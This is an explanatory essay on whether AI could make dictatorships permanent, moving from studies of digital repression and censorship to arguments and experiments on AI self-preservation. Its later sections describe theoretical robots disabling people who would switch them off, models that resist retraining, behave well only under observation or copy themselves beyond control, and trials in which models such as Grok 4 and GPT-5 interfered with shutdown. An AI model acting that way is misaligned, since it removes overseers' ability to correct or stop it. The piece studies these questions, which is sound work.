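Researchers have to compare countries to learn whether technology keeps regimes in power. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships using ratings of how much each one used digital tools against its citizens. These tools included internet shutdowns and online disinformation as well as AI surveillance, so the results are not about AI alone.

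They found that dictatorships with more digital repression had a lower risk of protest. These governments also used more torture and imprisonment, which suggests that the new tools help the police decide whom to arrest and do not replace older methods. The evidence that digital repression helps regimes last longer was much weaker. The link was small and statistically insignificant, and the researchers could not say whether it was causal.

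The study's result was statistically insignificant, but it could have missed a modest effect because regimes rarely fall. Suppose researchers observe two groups of dictatorships for a total of 600 years of rule each. If 4% of regimes in one group and 3% in the other fall each year, they will count about 24 collapses in the first and 18 in the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But if digital tools had cut the rate from 4% to 0.1%, the second group would have had about one collapse, and the difference would be hard to miss. The study therefore gives no sign that the digital tools of the time made dictatorships anything like permanent.

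Dictatorships seem to last longer than they used to. Democracy Digest reports that the same three researchers found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since then. If a dictatorship's chance of ending were the same every year, that chance would have fallen from about 10% a year to about 4%. Even at 4%, fewer than two dictatorships in a hundred would last a century.

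The rise also came too early for AI to be its main cause, since the police contracts in *AI-tocracy* start only in 2013. Better technology is one possible cause. Another is that dictators after the Cold War learned to hold elections that prolonged their rule, as Frantz and colleagues describe in earlier work that they cite in the same paper. The average can also rise because the fragile regimes have already fallen and the survivors get a year older every year.

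Surveillance can keep a regime from falling only if it stops the kind of event that would have brought the regime down. Yoo and Moon (2025) write in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that most authoritarian leaders lose power to insiders, for example in coups, yet research on digital repression is mostly about the general public. Frantz and colleagues say that mass protest has become the most frequent and destabilising threat to dictatorships. Both claims can be true, because protest may have become more important in recent decades, and a palace coup often removes a leader but leaves the regime in place. Cameras in public squares are most useful against protest and do little to stop a coup.

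A decline in protests is also hard to interpret. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) points out that governments decide how much to spend on preventing dissent by guessing what their opponents will do, and the opponents plan with the government's tools in mind. Protests might become rarer because the opposition has given up or is waiting for a better moment.

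Having the technology doesn't determine how a government will use it, either. Daminov compared 83 non-democratic regimes and noted that some technologically advanced ones seldom use covert repression, while some with poor technology use it heavily.

### Censorship and propaganda

In September 2025 a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a man who joked about this to a colleague on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Human censors could not read every private message in a country with more than a billion internet users, so the large platforms use software to scan text, pictures and video as people post them.

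Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, says that AI scans first and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. He also doubts that AI has made control cheap. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, about 12% more than its official military budget. That estimate is several years old, and nobody knows what China would have spent without AI. The fall in police hiring reported in *AI-tocracy* suggests that AI saved some money, but China may have spent it on watching more people.

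Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could take over more of the reviewers' work. TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of instructions that could be used to train such a model to find politically sensitive posts. An expert it interviewed expected this method to be much more efficient and precise than searching for keywords and checking the results by hand. The dataset shows that someone was trying to build such a system, but not how well it worked.

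China censors its chatbots. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the China scholar Truex interviewed two leading researchers on the subject, Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan. Pan said that chatbots clearly stopped responding to questions about forbidden people and events after the government required them to censor their answers. She once asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, for ticket prices and opening times at a section of the Great Wall. Mao Zedong came up in the answer, and the whole conversation vanished.

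Propaganda can also enter a model through its training text. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a language model additional training on documents coordinated by the Chinese state. In answer to one question, the retrained model said that China was a democracy. The effect was stronger in Chinese than in English. The researchers warn that models give extra weight to what they learned most recently, so the same documents would probably have less effect in a model's original training.

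A biased answer is useful to a ruler only if people believe it. Roberts told Truex that studies of personally targeted messages had not found large effects so far. Pan doubts that the persuasion seen in experiments would carry over to normal life, where many sources compete for people's attention. But a dictator can reduce that competition. China already blocks ChatGPT, so most people there use domestic chatbots that the government can regulate. Roberts and Pan both worry that if most people get their information from a few models, whoever controls those models would have a great deal of influence.

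### Policing and the trade in surveillance

Outside China, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that many women kept defying the code, and that in January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people. So even with AI cameras, Iran still depended in its worst crisis on men who were willing to shoot. The autonomous drones Amodei describes would remove that dependence.

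Russian authorities used cameras in the Moscow metro to identify Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a solo protest in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violated the right to privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court by then, so the ruling probably constrains countries that still obey the court more than it constrains Russia.

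Many governments buy such tools abroad. Frantz and colleagues cite research that found surveillance technology from the Chinese company Huawei in more than a dozen authoritarian countries. They also cite reports that private firms in Israel, a democracy, had sold spying software to governments including those of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. In a paper on the AI trade, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) cite press reports about Myanmar, Uganda and Zambia. Such purchases show that a government wanted more control but are very weak evidence of whether it gained any.

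Buying technology also makes a ruler depend on the seller. Pan pointed out that China could withdraw its models from foreign governments, and American companies could do the same. Losing access could bring down a dictator who relied on AI to stay in power. The risk is smaller with the models that Chinese developers release for anyone to download, since a government can keep running its copy. Dissidents can download these models too, and Pan noted that users can retrain them to weaken their political restrictions.

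Democracies use similar tools. In 2025 the British Home Office promoted live facial recognition as a way to catch "high-harm offenders", in an announcement cited by *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint that compares countries, says that elected governments sometimes adopt practices like those of autocracies, though Frantz and colleagues say that democracies use such practices less on average. A camera system that finds burglars could find protesters just as well, so the difference lies in what the law allows and whether anyone can enforce it. Roberts believes AI cannot substitute for elections, the rule of law or the separation of powers. Without them, the technology is more dangerous to a dictatorship's citizens, and perhaps also to the ruler, because nobody can safely tell him when it is wrong.

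### The dictator's information problem

A ruler who frightens people makes it hard to find out what they think. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, was one of the most pervasive in history. In 1989 it had almost 100,000 regular employees and at least half a million informants for a population of about 16 million, according to *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright). The Berlin Wall fell that November. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) uses East Germany as an example of how hidden anger can bring down a regime unexpectedly. When everyone conceals their opinions, a minor protest can show people how many others agree with them, and it may then spread too fast for the police to contain.

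Some writers, including the historian Yuval Harari, expect AI to solve this problem by letting a central government process far more information than officials could. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues the opposite. Officials in a dictatorship falsify figures that affect their careers, and AI trained on false figures will reproduce them. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, for example, some officials improved the statistics by moving people into city apartments, where they later became poor again. Democracies have biased data too, but newspapers, courts and voters can expose the mistakes. In a dictatorship, an algorithm trained on past arrests could keep sending the police after the same groups, and its results would seem to confirm what the leader already believed.

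Farrell later called these arguments "plausibility claims" and pointed to a test of them by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, with a model that a Chinese company had built to judge political sensitivity. According to Yang's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they really thought. People who are afraid don't write the sentences that a censor's AI would need to learn from, which Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

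In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper. An AI trained on banned posts would not have learned to remove pictures of them, because until then a blank page was harmless. The protests followed nearly three years of strict pandemic controls, and PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the movement grew for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance. On 7 December the government relaxed most of the controls, though it also detained some of the protesters. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, but it helped the government punish people afterwards, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

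A reader of Farrell's essay commented that China's Communist Party had ruled since 1949 without especially good information about public opinion. The reader attributed its durability to its origins in revolution and civil war, which left it with a loyal elite and close ties to the army. This is a strong objection to any claim that bad data will bring the party down, and equally to the claim that AI explains why it has lasted, because it ruled for most of that time without AI.

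### Whether better surveillance would solve it

Yang found that adding more posts from Weibo barely helped the AI, because they left out the same things as the existing data. Adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, according to Farrell. But Law writes that such additions do not make up for the bias in the domestic data, partly because people inside China use different coded language. Both accounts could be right if foreign data solve part of the problem. Yang and Roberts, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, also conclude that data from democracies are valuable to AI used for repression.

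A permanent worldwide dictatorship, like Forethought's dominant institution or the world government that Caplan feared, would have no free country from which to collect honest speech. It could keep old archives, but they would become less useful as people invented new ways to complain.

A government can also collect information that does not depend on what people say in public. Phones, payments and cameras record behaviour, and Frantz and colleagues think this data could help dictators spot discontent early. Bypassing local officials would also make it harder for them to lie. But officials can still manipulate an automated system. During the pandemic, Chinese cities used a phone app that automatically gave each person a green, yellow or red health code and stopped people with red codes from travelling. In 2022 some banks in Henan province froze deposits after a corruption scandal, and local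 officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from coming to protest.

Another difficulty, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, is that dangerous opponents are rare. They imagine a program that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99% of people correctly. It would find nearly all of the ten but would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The first row of the table below is their example, and the other rows show results for more accurate programs.

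| Accuracy | Innocent people flagged | Real threats flagged | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10,000 | about 10 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | about 10 | 1% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 10 | 9% |
| 99.999% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

At 99% accuracy, a country of 1.4 billion people would have about 14 million false alarms. If the police act on them, they anger people who had been loyal or indifferent. If the police raise the threshold for an alarm, they miss more of the real threats. The table shows that Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. There is a trade-off at any given level of accuracy, but each improvement makes it less severe, and a ruler doesn't need a perfect program. People now have to check the alarms, which is slow. AI that could investigate each one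 as well as a detective would remove most of that delay, as long as it didn't repeat the first program's mistakes.

A ruler may also care very little about false alarms. Pan has argued that Chinese officials will accept many of them to avoid missing a real threat, and that this leads to mass internment. She thinks the 2022 lockdowns caused a backlash because they hurt a large share of the population. She doubts there will be much opposition if mistakes fall on a small minority while most people notice only a drop in street crime. More accurate AI could therefore protect a regime by giving fewer people a reason to hate it.

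Anastasopoulos and Lian's better argument is that people adapt. Once citizens know which words or movements attract attention, they avoid them, and the program has to learn again. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang similarly says that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough. Both claims depend on AI learning from past examples, as it does now. A system that could interpret behavior well enough to work out what a protester's blank sheet of paper meant would need fewer examples. But it still could not detect intentions that people had not yet formed, and many people who join a protest had no plan to do so a week earlier.

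Insiders are far fewer than citizens, so false alarms are less of a problem when a ruler monitors them, and the ruler can collect much more information about each one. China already does a little of this. According to research that Frantz and colleagues cite, it often leaves complaints about local corruption online so that the central government can monitor local officials. But generals and security chiefs know how the surveillance system works, and some of them run it. The officials in Henan used it against depositors who wanted their money back. A security chief could use the same access to hide a plot from the ruler or to find out who might be willing to join it.

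## The arguments that AI systems would put their own survival first

Sutskever also predicted that the first AGIs will put their own survival first unless developers set their goals correctly. If so, a ruler who replaced his security chief with an AI system might be unable to replace the AI. People have made three arguments for similar conclusions. The instrumental argument is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. The selection argument is that the systems that last longest and spread most will become the most common, whatever their designers wanted. The imitation argument is that AI systems learn from human writing and may imitate the many characters in it who fear death or the machines that rebel.

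### Survival as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the best-known early case for the instrumental argument. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, is a robot built to play chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't win any more games once somebody unplugs it, so if it can foresee and prevent this, doing so is part of the best plan for winning at chess. Omohundro expected such a robot to resist its owner, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all without any fear of death. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, he calls these behaviours drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He thought careful designers could prevent them.

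Omohundro assumed that advanced AI would be highly rational. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip without ending up better off. He expected that an AI that could rewrite itself would find and remove such inconsistencies until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure that it would, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may gain very little by removing them.

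Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate aims would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His first example is survival, which would help any agent whose goal extends some way into the future, even if the agent places no value on its own existence. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI could likewise try to prevent people from switching it off without feeling any emotion about it.

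An AI that protects itself only to achieve a goal has little reason to do so when the goal can be achieved just as well without it. For example, a program that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any one copy. Bostrom therefore considers it more fundamental for such an agent to preserve its goals than to preserve a particular machine. It might accept a shutdown if a copy would continue its work, but resist retraining that would change its goals. If engineers offered to replace the chess robot with a stronger player that had the same goal, the robot's best plan would be to let them. So the instrumental argument doesn't support Sutskever's phrase "above all else".

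In a 2019 Facebook exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a robot whose only reward comes from delivering coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off. If the person would have stopped the robot 1% of the time, pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%, and nothing in the robot's goal counts against harming the person.

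The conclusion depends on the button being safe for the robot to press. If pressing it carried a 2% chance that other people would destroy the robot, the robot's best plan would be to leave the person alone. The neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly objected that humans would retaliate against a murderous robot. He added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

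The robot must also be able to represent its own shutdown. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that an algorithm's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. An ordinary chess program searches positions on a board, and none of its possible moves would stop someone from unplugging it. This is a good answer to the claim that existing chess programs are dangerous, but a much weaker one for an agent that can run commands on a computer, because such an agent can read a shutdown script and edit it like any other file.

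### How many goals favour survival

The coffee robot example shows that survival is useful for one goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined how widely this holds in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent takes actions to move between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

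Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle permanently into any one of three other outcomes. Its goal is unknown, so suppose also that each of the four outcomes has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties are then practically impossible, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best one time in four, and the optimal policy avoids it three times in four. If staying on left nine outcomes open, the optimal policy would avoid shutdown nine times in ten.

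The theorem doesn't depend on rewards being random. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with another outcome's makes that outcome best instead. Turner and colleagues use swaps like this to prove that, in a much larger class of environments, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including ways that have nothing to do with the game's score.

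Turner and colleagues' proof about shutdown assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy and maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. They acknowledge that even superhuman AI systems rarely learn optimal policies for complicated tasks, and that most real tasks hide some information from the agent. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved it. Patience also matters, because in their main example an agent that considers only the reward from its next step is just as likely to move towards few options as towards many.

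The theorem also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers do not choose goals at random. "Three times in four" is a share of possible goals in a toy problem, not an estimate of how often real AI would resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues make a similar point, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage the agent to seek power. Giving shutdown a very high reward would not work, because the agent would then have a reason to switch itself off.

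The paper's title refers to power, which the researchers define as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. A path that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second path is optimal twice as often. This can happen because a few goals with large payoffs can raise the average. Suppose one path is worth 10 points for one goal in three and nothing for the others, while a second path is worth 1 point for every goal. The first path has the higher average, but the second is better for two goals out of three.

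### The off-switch game

An agent that is certain of its goal has nothing to learn from a person who tries to switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that is less certain. Its goal is to do whatever is good for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

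Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, the action has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide and she always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving its off switch enabled.

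Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human always chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about its own goal. A lightning strike that switched the robot off would give it no such information, so the robot would still have a reason to protect itself from lightning.

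People make mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, in which it would be a bad idea to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. The table below shows the same calculation for a human who judges correctly nine times in ten, with the stakes still +1 and −1.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human is always right | Waiting, if the human is right 90% of the time |
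|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

With these stakes, the robot should wait only if the human is more likely to be right than it is. A robot that is 99% confident will override a human who is right 90% of the time, even though its only aim is to help her. If its confidence is justified, she will usually be better off, but if it is overconfident, she can no longer correct it.

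Designers could make the robot more willing to accept correction by making it doubt itself more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra doubt also makes it worse at its job. The robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants, and the loss from extra doubt grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

Other researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, because the original paper's assumptions about both are, in its view, typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied humans with limited powers of reasoning. In their model, too, an AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values. However, the last row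 of the table shows that a little uncertainty may not be enough.

The most important assumption is that the robot already aims at what is good for the human. A robot that cared only about chess would learn nothing useful from the human's disapproval, so the game's result does not apply to the case Sutskever warned about, where developers get the goals wrong. The game also assumes that the robot and the human play only once, and that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

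### LeCun's objection that nobody would build such a machine

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, started the 2019 debate by posting an article he had written with Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In LeCun's view, humans evolved drives such as self-preservation, and robots will not have them unless somebody builds them in.

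Russell's coffee robot contradicts the literal claim, because it has no survival drive but still disables anyone who might stop it. LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines gave them foolish goals and no safeguards. He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody would be stupid enough to build them.

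He also pointed out that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true when the agent can finish its goal and be sure that it has. Bostrom had already imagined an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting and testing them, because each check makes it slightly more certain of success and it has no other goal to pursue. A small penalty for using time or electricity would eventually stop it, but the designer has to think of including one. And some jobs, such as keeping a website running, have no natural end.

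LeCun wanted developers to be able to add new terms to a machine's objective whenever it misbehaved. Bostrom's point about preserving goals complicates this plan, because an agent has a reason to prevent any correction that it expects will make it pursue its present goal less. Developers would need either a mechanism that the agent couldn't block or a design like the one in the off-switch game, where the agent benefits from correction.

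LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell cited this as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. The example also supports LeCun, since the company noticed the problem and changed the objective. But Facebook's software could not foresee the change or do anything to stop it, so the episode is weak evidence about whether people could correct a system with those abilities.

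LeCun expected that if safeguards failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second AI to neutralise it. He claimed the second AI would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, understood Russell to be worried that such defensive AIs would have weapons and might have flawed goals themselves.

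Bengio thought the disagreement was about how much risk each side would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of giving AI the right goals, while Russell was not. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorem, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written as TurnTrout, that nobody realised they should be arguing about how probable it is, given what people believe about an AI's likely objectives, that seeking power would be optimal or that the AI would learn to seek it.

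LeCun claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. As evidence, he said that animals that don't live in groups, such as orangutans, don't try to dominate one another. His claim is wrong for an ideal planner, which pursues an instrumental goal whenever doing so improves its chances of success. It could be right for AI systems that learn many habits at once and plan imperfectly, but only experiments on them can show whether it is.

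### Gallow's objection that most goals don't need survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned how much instrumental convergence there is. He used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

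A hypothetical example shows how random desires can still produce a bias. An agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D, and it assigns each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss has the average value of C and D, so its value is rarely very high or very low. It is the best of the three options only about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% each for A and B.

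Gallow's last bias, towards keeping choices open, partly agrees with Turner's result, since staying on often keeps choices open. But Turner's model treats shutdown as a final state with a single reward, whereas the real world carries on after a machine stops. An AI that wanted a certain forest to survive might expect the forest to do equally well without it. It would then have no reason to resist being switched off, and even a small disadvantage to resisting would make accepting shutdown the better choice.

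A defender of the instrumental argument can reply that developers build AI systems to do jobs rather than giving them random desires. A system usually has to be running to do a job, so survival should be useful for more of the goals developers choose than for goals in general. But developers can also try to make accepting shutdown part of the job, and the argument doesn't show that they will fail. Gallow's finding about desires is more favorable to Bostrom, since it supports his view that an agent has a reason to protect its goals even when it has no special reason to protect itself.

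### Motives learned from human writing

Amodei objects to a newer, training-based version of the instrumental argument. In this version, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs. If gaining power helps with many of them, the model may learn a general habit of seeking power and apply it to the real world. Amodei thinks people who treat this outcome as inevitable mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his experience, neat theories about how AI will generalise from its training often turn out to be wrong.

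His main objection is that the argument assumes an AI relentlessly pursues "a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. A language model first learns from a huge amount of human writing, which gives it a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas". Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than install a new goal. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. A model that had learned to behave like a conscientious employee might stop mid-task when told to, as an employee does at the end of a shift.

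The instrumental argument also applies to agents with more than one goal. An agent with ten goals that all require it to be running has ten reasons to avoid shutdown. The argument would be weaker if the agent's motives included deferring to people, or if it had habits strong enough to override calculation. Amodei also accepts that models are becoming more coherent as they take on longer tasks, which makes them more like the planners in the theory. He defends a more moderate position, that training produces many strange behaviours for many reasons and that some of them will be persistent and dangerous.

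One of his examples is the imitation argument, which is that models are trained on a great deal of science fiction in which AI rebels against humanity, and this could shape their expectations about their own behavior. A model could also pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. An AI might then protect itself even when it gains nothing by doing so, including after it has finished its task.

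A model that imitated self-preservation would probably do so inconsistently. It might play a loyal assistant in one conversation and a computer fighting for its survival in another, depending on which kind of story the situation resembled. Human writing also includes many soldiers who give their lives for others and old people who die at peace, so imitation alone gives no reason to expect a model to put its survival "above all else".

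Imitation also makes evidence for the instrumental argument harder to interpret. The chess robot and the coffee robot have been famous examples for years, so a model's training data probably includes them. If a model explains that it must stay on to finish its work, it may have derived this from its goal or be repeating what its training data says about AI. An experimenter could help distinguish the two by testing whether the model still resists shutdown when it has no task left to finish.

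If imitation is the cause, developers could try to change the character the model learns. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution that describes how a good AI would behave, and Amodei expects this to work better than a list of rules. He has an interest in its success, but he admits that a model might behave well in tests and differently outside them.

### Selection by copying

Sutskever's explanation in *iHuman* was natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on things that vary, pass their traits on to later versions, and spread at different rates because of those traits. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, and that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that deceive people and gain power.

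A trait can spread even if it makes AI agents only slightly more likely to be copied. If 1% of the agents in use have a trait that makes people or programs copy them 10% more often than the others in each generation, about half of all agents will have it after 48 generations, and more than 99% will after 100. This can happen without anyone wanting it, including the agents. LeCun objects that machines lack survival drives because they did not evolve, but that does not answer this argument, which is that they will start to evolve.

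But at present developers and their customers decide which systems spread. The history of farming suggests that this matters a lot. Farmers bred from animals that were useful and easy to handle, and sheep are now very common because they suit farmers. Similarly, a company that finds a model resisting shutdown can retrain or withdraw it. As long as people do the selecting and can see what they are selecting, useful and obedient systems are the most likely to spread.

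However, people can only select for behaviour they can see. If a test for obedience fails to detect models that behave well only when watched, repeated testing could favour those models. Competition might also lead a company to keep a profitable system that it finds hard to control, and users who become attached to an AI companion might object when its developer tries to retire it. If AI systems could copy themselves and pay for their own computers without anyone's permission, developers would lose control of selection altogether, and the systems that remained would be those that were better at surviving and copying themselves.

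Training is a kind of selection too, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Suppose that developers train an agent on week-long tasks and count a task as a failure if the agent's program crashes and never restarts. The agent will learn to save its work and restart itself, as its developers want. But it might also treat an operator's deliberate shutdown like a crash. Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding the agent for accepting deliberate shutdowns during training, if it also learned to accept real ones.

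Even if natural selection, rather than developers, shaped AI systems, it would not necessarily produce systems that put their own survival first. Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, which does not always require an individual to live long. Many Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn. A line of AI models could likewise spread successfully even if each version accepted retirement, as long as a similar version replaced it.

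## Experiments that test AI models for self-preservation

Researchers have tested whether current models accept shutdown or replacement, usually by staging one of these events and recording what the model does. Many of the models resisted at least some of the time. Researchers largely agree about what the models did but disagree about why.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The largest study comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. In each trial, a model had control of an isolated computer and had to solve a series of easy maths problems, fetching them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could ask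 anyway and be shut down with the work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered. The rates varied widely between models and between versions of the instructions. The highest rate was 97% of trials, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, for a model explicitly instructed not to interfere.

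Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to allow the shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user prompt, which the person using the model writes. Developers normally want the system prompt to take precedence, so putting the instruction there should make a model more obedient. It is hard to see why a wish to survive would depend on which prompt an order came in, so this looks more like a flaw in how models rank instructions.

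BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small independent replication, in which a participant in a one-week research project ran Palisade's code 100 times on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model interfered with the shutdown in about 15% of runs, compared with 23% in Palisade's much larger sample. With only 100 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 22%, so the two results are roughly compatible.

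### Whether the instructions were unclear

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a reply to Palisade's first results, examined whether models resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted. A model cannot finish its maths problems if it also allows a shutdown halfway through. The team built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. It counted the model as compliant only if its next action was to request another problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

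| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the operators will wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

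In the first row, Gemini resisted the shutdown less than 93% of the time. It often just tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which Palisade would not have counted as resistance. When it failed to comply, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress. The wording in the third row also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearing up that misunderstanding.

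OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clearer wording and when the shutdown came after the task, in about 500 trials of each version. BlueDot's participant tried the clearer wording on o4-mini and saw no resistance in 100 runs. A model that never fails in 1,000 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could matter if people use it millions of times a day.

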